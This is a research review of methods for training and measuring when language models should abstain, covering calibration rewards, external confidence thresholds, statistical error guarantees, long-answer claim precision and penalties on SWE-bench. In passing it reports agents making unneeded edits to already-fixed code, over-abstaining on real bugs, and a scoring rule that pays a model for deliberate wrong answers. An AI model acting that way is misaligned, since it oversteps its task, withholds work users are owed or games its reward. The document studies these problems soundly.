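When explicit thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues had the model state a confidence p with each answer. A rule outside the model withholds the answer if p is below a threshold t. The model no longer sees a threshold, and its reward is the average reward under this rule across all thresholds from 0 to 1.

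They first rescale the rewards to keep the penalties finite. Multiplying each reward by 2(1 − t) and adding 2t − 1 gives 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is the better choice at a given threshold.

Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer that the rule lets through then scores 2v − 1.

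1. The answer goes through at thresholds from 0 to p, which contributes p(2v − 1) to the average.
2. The rule withholds it at thresholds from p to 1. The area under 2t − 1 over that range is p − p².
3. Adding the two parts gives 2pv − p + p − p², so

reward = 2p·v − p²

Because v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this equals v − (p − v)², or v minus the Brier score.

If the model states confidence p in an answer whose true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. For the station's opening year, where q is 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 50% or 90% earns 0.45. An honest report earns q² on average, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

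The Behavioral Alignment Score averages the same decisions without rescaling the penalties, so its score for a wrong answer has no lower limit. With the rescaling used here, a wrong answer loses at most 1 point. Rescaling makes training more stable but gives less weight to strict thresholds, where confident errors do the most harm.

Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT had already reached the same reward by different reasoning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), they added the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They proved that the combined reward encourages both correct answers and calibrated confidence.

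The logarithmic score rewards honesty but doesn't have both properties. It gives ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model says so. If the logarithmic score is added to the correctness reward, the model earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 0.

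### How good is trained confidence?

Wu and colleagues tested their models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. AUROC measures how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and signal-to-noise gain measures how much the external rule improves the ratio of right to wrong answers.

| Model | Forced-answer accuracy | AUROC | Signal-to-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|
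| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.084 |
| Same model, ordinary rewards | 36% | 0.79 | 0.101 |
| Same model, one confidence per answer | 40% | 0.90 | 0.802 |
| Same model, product of confidences for each step | 39% | 0.88 | 0.806 |
| o4-mini | 53% | 0.74 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.207 |

The main result is the small model's gain of 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Training greatly improved the small model's ability to identify its own errors, with no loss of accuracy. The comparison favours the small model in one respect, because Wu and colleagues trained it on mathematics with this kind of reward but only prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence.

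A larger gain also doesn't mean fewer errors. A gain of 0.806 multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2, from about 0.6 to 1.4. GPT-5's ratio rises only from about 2.1 to 2.6, but averaged over all thresholds, it would still give more right answers for each wrong one than the model with the larger gain.

In this test, a rule outside the models applied the threshold and decided which answers to withhold. The results therefore show that the models' stated confidence was useful, but not that the models could follow a threshold as an instruction. Wu and colleagues trained only one version to do that, and it was the one that failed.

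They also tried a confidence score that the model never states. They trained most of these models with a second network, called the critic, that predicts the reward. Using the critic's prediction as the confidence score gave an even higher gain of 1.202. On SimpleQA, however, its gain was only 0.211, compared with 0.411 for the model that stated one confidence per answer.

SimpleQA tested transfer, since the training had covered only mathematics. The AUROC of the model that gives one confidence score per answer rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although the model got only 6% of the questions right. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues call this comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but they report errors of 0.45 for Gemini and 0.31 for Grok.

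An error of 0.46 is too large for the external rule to work as intended. With a cut-off of 50%, the rule made the right decision on 54% of questions, either giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. Always abstaining would have been right on 94%, so the rule must have let through at least 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and at most 6 right ones. The model's ability to rank answers carried over to factual questions, but its confidence levels would need recalibrating.

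Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks about supplied paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six question sets it had not trained on.

| Method | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | New sets: calibration error | New sets: AUROC |
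|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary rewards | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary rewards, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary rewards, answer's token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Calibration rewards | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration rewards barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1% with them and 63.0% with ordinary rewards. MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, says calibration error fell by up to 90%, which describes the drop from 0.37 to 0.03 on familiar questions. On new question sets, the error fell by about half and remained large enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a cut-off.

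Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers best, despite being poorly calibrated. For familiar questions, a builder might therefore do as well by recalibrating a score the model already provides. The advantage of trained confidence was clearer on new questions.

He et al. compared their obedient model with RLCR with an external cut-off. They scored a right answer as 1 − t and a wrong one as −t, where t is the threshold, and averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. RLCR scored higher with 4 billion parameters (0.235 vs 0.214), but the obedient model scored higher with 30 billion (0.261 vs 0.236). The two larger models had similar error rates at equal coverage, so the obedient model was not clearly better at choosing which answers to give, but it could reach lower coverage when the threshold was strict.

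One of He and colleagues' results makes the smaller RLCR model look more overconfident than it was. On average, its precision fell short of the threshold by 0.090, compared with 0.013 for the obedient model. But they count precision as zero when a model gives no answers, so a model that abstains on everything at t = 0.9 and meets the other nine thresholds gets an average shortfall of 0.9/10 = 0.090. The RLCR model's shortfall is exactly 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks, which suggests that it was too cautious at the strictest level rather than overconfident.

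The RLCR model also stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so moving the external cut-off from 0.72 to 0.78 would not change which answers pass. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that rewards more varied confidence values. The method also rewards the model for keeping coverage high at a chosen error rate, instead of scoring each confidence value separately.

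### Comparisons at the same coverage

Two papers from October 2026 compared abstention training with external thresholds. Zhang and colleagues used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They tested three ways of training a model to abstain:

- R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on examples that mark which questions it doesn't know.
- TruthRL rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1.
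- UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

Their alternative, called TAPS, trains the model only to answer correctly and then applies an external threshold to a confidence score. In the best version, this score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They also applied a threshold to the original models, using semantic entropy as the score. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times.

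In each row of this table, every method answers the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain. The figures are the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model, external threshold | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
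| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly outperformed R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL was small. Against three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, TAPS had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. TAPS led by 5 points on Qwen3-8B, but TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

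TruthRL beat the external threshold on the original models because its training had also improved the answers themselves. It was no better at choosing when to abstain. Of the answers it withheld, 84% would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare abstention training with a model that has had equally good training in answering.

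The three versions of TruthRL also show how hard it is to set coverage through training. Their rewards for abstaining were −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Yet coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it stayed between 73% and 74%.

Terven and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt. They trained four versions of Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested them at 0.65 and 0.85. For the external threshold, the basic score was P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. They also trained a separate selector to judge answers, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. These are the average results on TriviaQA.

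| Method | Coverage | Wrong answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decision, version with the highest utility | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Trained decision, version closest to the selector's coverage | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 |
| P(True), recalibrated, external threshold | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector, external threshold | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector answered more questions than recalibrated P(True), and a smaller share of its answers was wrong. A trained decision had almost the same average coverage but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%, but the coverage of the model trained on all three thresholds fell by only about 2 percentage points.

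This is weak evidence against trained decisions in general. Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, and their rewards were the same as those He and colleagues used with b fixed at 1, a setting in which He and colleagues' model ignored the threshold. Terven and colleagues noticed part of the problem, which is that if all the attempts in a group are answers, changing t shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift.

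The selector also had trouble with new questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, 43% of the answers it let through were marked wrong, and its utility was −0.012. Some of the answers marked wrong were right but didn't match the reference wording. A partial check by hand raised the utility estimate to −0.004, which was within the margin of error of zero. The selector was still better than recalibrated P(True), but not clearly better than always abstaining.

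### Can a held-out set guarantee the error rate?

An external threshold can come with a statistical guarantee, which an instruction in a prompt cannot. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method called CIC. It uses a held-out set of questions with known answers that played no part in training:

1. The model answers every question, and each answer gets a confidence score and a mark for right or wrong.
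2. For each possible cut-off, the system counts the answers that would go through and the errors among them.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for chance.
4. It chooses the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit within the target.

Suppose a cut-off lets through 500 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. CIC can calculate the limit in two ways. Hoeffding's formula is simple:

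limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of answers let through and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses the exact probabilities for counts of right and wrong answers, is about 5.8%. *COIN* (2025), an earlier method, also used the Clopper–Pearson limit. Both limits are low enough for a target of 10%, but not for 5%.

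Establishing a low error rate takes many answers. Even if a cut-off lets through no errors, the system needs 59 answers to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to establish that it is below 1%. If no cut-off passes, CIC returns none.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on two question sets, splitting the data at random 100 times. With a target error rate of 5% and the Clopper–Pearson limit, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 11.5% when it answered everything. Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, had no acceptable cut-off in 99 of the 100 splits. In the other split, its test error rate was 5.7%, above the target.

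That result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the whole procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, CIC either returns no cut-off or returns one that meets the target. When it almost always returns none, a cut-off that it does return may have passed by luck, and the guarantee gives little assurance that it meets the target.

Trying many cut-offs also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The proof handles this by fixing K cut-offs in advance and using δ/K for each. With 20 cut-offs, the limits in the example rise to about 7.1% and 11.7%. But the published algorithm tries every score in the held-out set as a cut-off and uses the full δ each time. Dong and Shinnou justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which checks cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their algorithm continues after failures and keeps the last cut-off that passes, so the proof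 does not cover it.

They also assume that the error rate changes almost steadily in one direction as the cut-off moves. This assumption can fail. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, withholding the least confident answers to biomedical questions raised the error rate. Lin (2026) accepts this problem in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* and claims control of the error rate only as the held-out set becomes very large. For a guarantee with a limited held-out set, it is safer to fix a short list of cut-offs and use δ/K.

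Even a correct calculation holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the held-out ones. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied a threshold of 0.75 to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the system answered 29% of them and scored lower than if it had always abstained. Going from PopQA to TriviaQA made the system too cautious, which did less harm. Changing the model or prompt can also invalidate the guarantee.

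The guarantee also depends on accurate marking. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference. A sentence that matched the reference except for a wrong date might pass such a test, and it would then not count as an error under the guarantee.

CIC controls the average error rate, whereas behavioural calibration requires each answer to meet a minimum probability of being correct. To apply t = 0.9 in this way, the builder needs to turn the score into a calibrated probability and compare that with 0.9.

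### Choosing a design

| | Trained decision | Trained confidence | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Good in one study, poor in the others | Good, but limited by the confidence values the model uses | Good |
| **Cost** | Retraining, but no extra step for each answer | Retraining and a short addition to each answer | Labelled questions, plus scoring for each answer |
| **Access needed** | Ability to retrain the model | Ability to retrain the model | Varies from ordinary replies to internal activations |
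| **New kinds of question** | Coverage still responds, but precision can fall far below t | Ranking partly carries over, but cut-offs may need resetting | Cut-offs need checking and often resetting |

If the answers and scores stay the same, an external threshold cannot produce the reversals that Moon found in instructed runs. It works best when the model always gives an answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding an external threshold to a model trained to abstain can only lower its coverage, because the system has no answer to release when the model declines.

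Training a selector can take less time than training the model to make the decision itself. In the experiments by Terven and colleagues, each reinforcement-learning run took about 2 hours and each selector run about 40 minutes, not counting the time to prepare the answers the selector learned from. The selector then adds a scoring step to every answer. Semantic entropy needs no training but takes a lot of compute to use. Dong and Shinnou, for example, sampled ten replies per question. Once fitted to labelled answers, a probe adds very little computation.

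How well a threshold works depends partly on how many labelled questions are used to recalibrate the scores. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to OLMo 3's raw P(True) scores, the result was −0.89 points per question. Recalibrating with 100 labelled questions raised it to −0.04, still slightly worse than always abstaining. With 200 it was 0.02, and with 2,540 it was 0.04. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred labels, although a strict error guarantee could need more.

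Many commercial services do not provide the internal activations required for a probe or the token probabilities required for P(True). Anyone can still ask a model for its confidence or compare several replies. A person using a chatbot with no system around it can set the threshold only through the prompt, so training models to apply the threshold better would help ordinary users most.

No design reliably handles new kinds of question. If labels are available for the new questions, an external threshold is easier to repair, because the builder can move the cut-off without retraining the model. Without labels, trained confidence has some advantage over a separate classifier, judging by the MIT results. In either case, the builder should check precision on a sample of the new questions before relying on the old cut-off.

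No study has yet made the most useful comparison, which is between a model that has learned to follow thresholds in its prompt and a probe on a model equally well trained to answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test the first kind of model, and He and colleagues did not compare theirs with such a probe. Testing both on the same questions, including some question sets that neither was trained on, would show whether a model that applies the threshold itself can match a good external system.

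## How can long answers be measured?

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one short answer, so each reply was right, wrong or an abstention. A biography, a report or a worked solution makes many claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. In their framework, Kalai and colleagues count any biography that contains a falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are.

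This all-or-nothing rule is too strict for long answers. Suppose a biography makes 50 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so at a threshold of 0.9 the model would have to decline to write the biography, even though on average 49 of the 50 claims would be right.

A cautious model that doubts the year a station opened has better options than saying "I don't know". It can leave the date out, give only the decade, or give the year and flag it as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover all such replies. But their description of behavioural calibration allows them, because the model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident".

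### Coverage and precision of claims

For long answers, the two measures become:

- coverage, the information the model keeps divided by the information in its full answer
- precision, the number of kept claims that are true divided by the number of claims kept.

Suppose a model's history of the station makes ten claims, including that the station opened in 1874. It actually opened in 1876, and eight of the other nine claims are true. Each claim is worth one unit of information, and giving only the decade of the opening is worth half a unit.

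| Treatment of the date | Claims kept | True claims | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "1874" | 10 | 8 | 100% | 80% |
| Delete it | 9 | 8 | 90% | 89% |
| Replace it with "the 1870s" | 10 | 9 | 95% | 90% |

Deleting the date removes an error, while replacing it with the decade turns the error into a true claim and keeps more information. If 1874 had been right, deleting it would have lowered precision from 90% to 89%, and replacing it would have left precision unchanged.

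The threshold now applies to each version of a claim. If the model is 70% sure of 1874 and 95% sure of the 1870s, it should give the year at t = 0.5, the decade at t = 0.9 and no date at t = 0.99. A flagged claim stays in the text, but the tester can count it as withheld.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested a method they call selective abstraction:

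1. The model writes a full answer.
2. It splits the answer into short claims, each giving one fact about one thing.
3. It states its confidence in each claim.
4. For each claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly general versions, such as "born in Poland" and "born in Europe" for "born in Warsaw", and states its confidence in each.
5. A rule outside the model selects the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
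6. The model turns the selected claims back into continuous text.

Five models were tested on 183 requests for biographies from FactScore and 76 questions from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on 38 subjects. A checking system searched Wikipedia for support for each claim and marked the claim wrong if it found none.

This table compares selective abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold. The figures are areas under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. Each pair of figures uses only the range of coverage that both methods reached.

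| Model | FactScore, deleting | FactScore, generalising | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Generalising was better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 21% on FactScore and 13% on LongFact. Its advantage over a simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once, was smaller, at 7% and 8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting claims instead of deleting them, whether or not the model writes a series of versions.

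A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b shows what happens to the text.

| Threshold | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% |
| 98% | 18% | 83% |

At 75%, a wrong birth date in August 1899 became "the 1890s", which is right, but the text still dated Cukor's death to August 1993, ten years too late. At 98%, the text included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

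Precision was below the threshold at both strict settings. The gap was wider in a test of ten biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, where only 36% of claims were right at a threshold of 80%. Raising the threshold made the answers more reliable, but the models' stated confidence was too high for the threshold to be an accurate guide to precision.

More reliable answers are not always more useful. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and generalised answers without telling it which was which. It preferred the generalised answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For answers written by GPT-5.2, however, it preferred the original 12 to 3, probably because these answers had fewer errors to remove, so generalising them lost more than it gained.

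### Thresholds written into the prompt

Goren and colleagues also tested whether models could apply the threshold themselves. In one prompt, they told the model to include only information in which it was at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident. In another, they told it to revise an earlier answer by removing or generalising any claim below the threshold.

Neither prompt worked. The results for the three thresholds were close together, and errors did not consistently fall as coverage fell. But the same two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, showed a clear trade-off between coverage and errors when an outside rule applied a threshold to their stated confidence. Their stated confidence was therefore informative, but they didn't use that information to follow the instruction.

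The test was small, with only 36 biographies and two related models. The revision prompt may also have hidden some response to the threshold, because at every setting it included an instruction to remove or generalise any claim the model was uncertain about. At a threshold of 10%, a claim with 60% confidence should stay, but this instruction required the model to change it. A better test would leave the instruction out and include a t = 0 run.

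### Flagging doubtful steps

Removing one step from a mathematical solution can make the rest impossible to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the whole solution and highlighted the doubtful steps. Their model outputs its confidence in each step and a short explanation. A rule then highlights every step whose confidence is below the threshold.

Training was difficult because nobody had marked the individual steps as right or wrong. The only label was whether the final answer was right. Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number and applied the same reward as in their response-level training. They tried two ways of combining them:

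- The product of the confidences is the chance that every step is right if errors are independent. In practice, errors tend to occur together. Ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which may suit a wrong solution even if 80% is much too high for most of its steps.
- The minimum is the confidence of the weakest step. To reach 11%, the model has to give at least one step that figure, which encourages it to find the likeliest mistake.

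This table shows the step-level results on BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging whether each step was right.

| Model | Steps right | AUROC | Signal-to-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 56% | 0.62 | 0.027 |
| Same model, trained with the product | 50% | 0.74 | 0.183 |
| Same model, trained with the minimum | 54% | 0.79 | 0.301 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 0.60 | 0.068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 0.72 | 0.019 |

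Training clearly improved the small model's ability to locate its errors, especially with the minimum. But a gain of 0.183 raises the small model's ratio of right to wrong steps only from about 1.0 to 1.2. Gemini's ratio rises from about 8.2 to 8.3, so its unflagged steps are still far more reliable.

Gemini also ranked its steps almost as well as the model trained with the product. Its gain was probably low because its confidence was almost always high. At a cut-off of 50%, its flags were no more accurate than flagging nothing, so a higher cut-off might have been much more useful.

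Wu and colleagues also tried scoring individual steps by the critic's prediction of the reward. That prediction fell when the solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

### How should claims be split and valued?

Precision depends on how the tester divides the text into claims. Suppose a model says that someone born in Kraków was "born in Warsaw, Poland". This is wrong if the tester counts it as one claim, but half right if the tester counts it as two, "born in Warsaw" and "born in Poland".

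Goren and colleagues had each model split its own answers into claims. The average number of claims in a biography ranged from 29 for Qwen3-4B to 70 for gpt-oss-120b. Longer answers may explain much of the difference, but finer splitting could contribute too. Using the same splitter for every model would make their precision easier to compare.

Measured coverage also depends on how the text is split into claims. When gpt-oss-120b turned its selected claims back into text and that text was split again, coverage rose to 103.7% of its earlier value. The model had been told not to add anything, so Goren and colleagues suspect that the second split caused the increase.

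To value a claim, they count how many things it could describe:

information = 1 − log(things that fit the claim)/log(all things of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the broader claim keeps about 70% of the information. If station openings were spread evenly over 200 years, giving the decade of an opening instead of the year would keep 57% of the information (log 20/log 200).

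These values are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. For 500 claims, Goren and colleagues compared them with estimates that a GPT-6 Astra agent made using web search. The two differed by 0.135 on average, about a third of the value of "born in London". The differences mostly cancelled out, so the measure is more reliable for averages than for single claims.

Rarity is also different from usefulness. The decade is enough for someone who wants to know whether the station is older than the First World War, but not for someone planning its 150th anniversary. Precision doesn't measure how useful claims are, so a model can raise it with sentences like the one about Cukor's old age, and coverage is needed to detect this.

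### Claims that depend on each other

Changing one claim can make another unclear. If a model removes the name of a film, a later claim about "its" screenplay no longer identifies the film. Goren and colleagues checked 619 claims in ten biographies and found 114 dependencies between claims, but generalising or removing claims left only four of the dependent claims unclear.

Errors that occur together are a bigger problem for the statistics. If a model confuses two people with the same name, one mistake can produce a dozen wrong claims. The number of independent claims is then roughly

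claims/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With 36 biographies of 60 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,160 claims are worth only about 310 independent ones. Goren and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling individual claims, so the margins are probably too narrow. Resampling whole answers would avoid this.

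They also offer a method that, like CIC, chooses a threshold to meet a target error rate. Its guarantee depends on all claims being interchangeable, which is doubtful when several come from the same answer. The proof also seems to count removed claims as correct. If a system removes 50 of 100 claims and five of the remaining 50 are wrong, the error rate is 5% by that count but 10% among the claims a reader sees.

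### Stated penalties in coding tests

SWE-bench gives a coding agent a bug report from a real software project and runs tests on the agent's changes to the code, called a patch. A failed patch and no patch both score 0. Kalai and colleagues say established tests such as SWE-bench should state a threshold and penalty. With a penalty of 3 for a failed patch, an agent should submit a patch only if the patch has more than a 75% chance of passing.

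Figures from *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) show how much this could matter. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench checked by software engineers. The prompts stated no penalty, but we can apply one to the results. The scores are points per 100 runs.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Precision | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
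| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% | 34 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 30 | −10 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | −11 | −122 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | −63 | −224 |

Claude leads at a penalty of 1, while Gemini loses least at a penalty of 3. But many of Gemini's missing patches were not decisions to abstain. In all five runs of one task, it repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit. A test with penalties should count such runs as failures to finish.

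Patches that the test software can't run also need a separate count. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), better guidance raised the share of tasks with a patch that could be tested, but not the share of those patches that passed.

An agent may deliberately submit nothing because it doubts its patch or because it believes the code needs no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks where the bug had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

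Prompting GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain, raised its correct abstentions from 60.5% to 88.5%. But on 150 tasks where the bug was only partly fixed, the same prompt raised its wrong abstentions from 77.3% to 93.6%. The model fixed only 24% of these bugs when it started from the original code, so some of its abstentions might have been sensible under a heavy penalty. We can't tell from an empty patch whether the model doubted its ability or thought the work was done.

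The prompt should therefore offer two separate replies, "no change needed" and "not confident enough to submit". The first is an answer, which can be right or wrong, and only the second is an abstention.

The choice of coding test matters too. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that 18 models solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the best of them have little to gain by abstaining at moderate thresholds. Newer tests often keep the same kind of scoring. *APEX-SWE* (2026), for example, ranks models only by whether their first attempt passes, so it could also add a stated penalty for failed attempts.

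A penalty would still give no credit for partial work. An agent that can't fix a bug may be able to identify its cause or write a test that reproduces it, which could save a developer hours. The tester would have to decide beforehand how much this partial work is worth, as with the decade of the station's opening.
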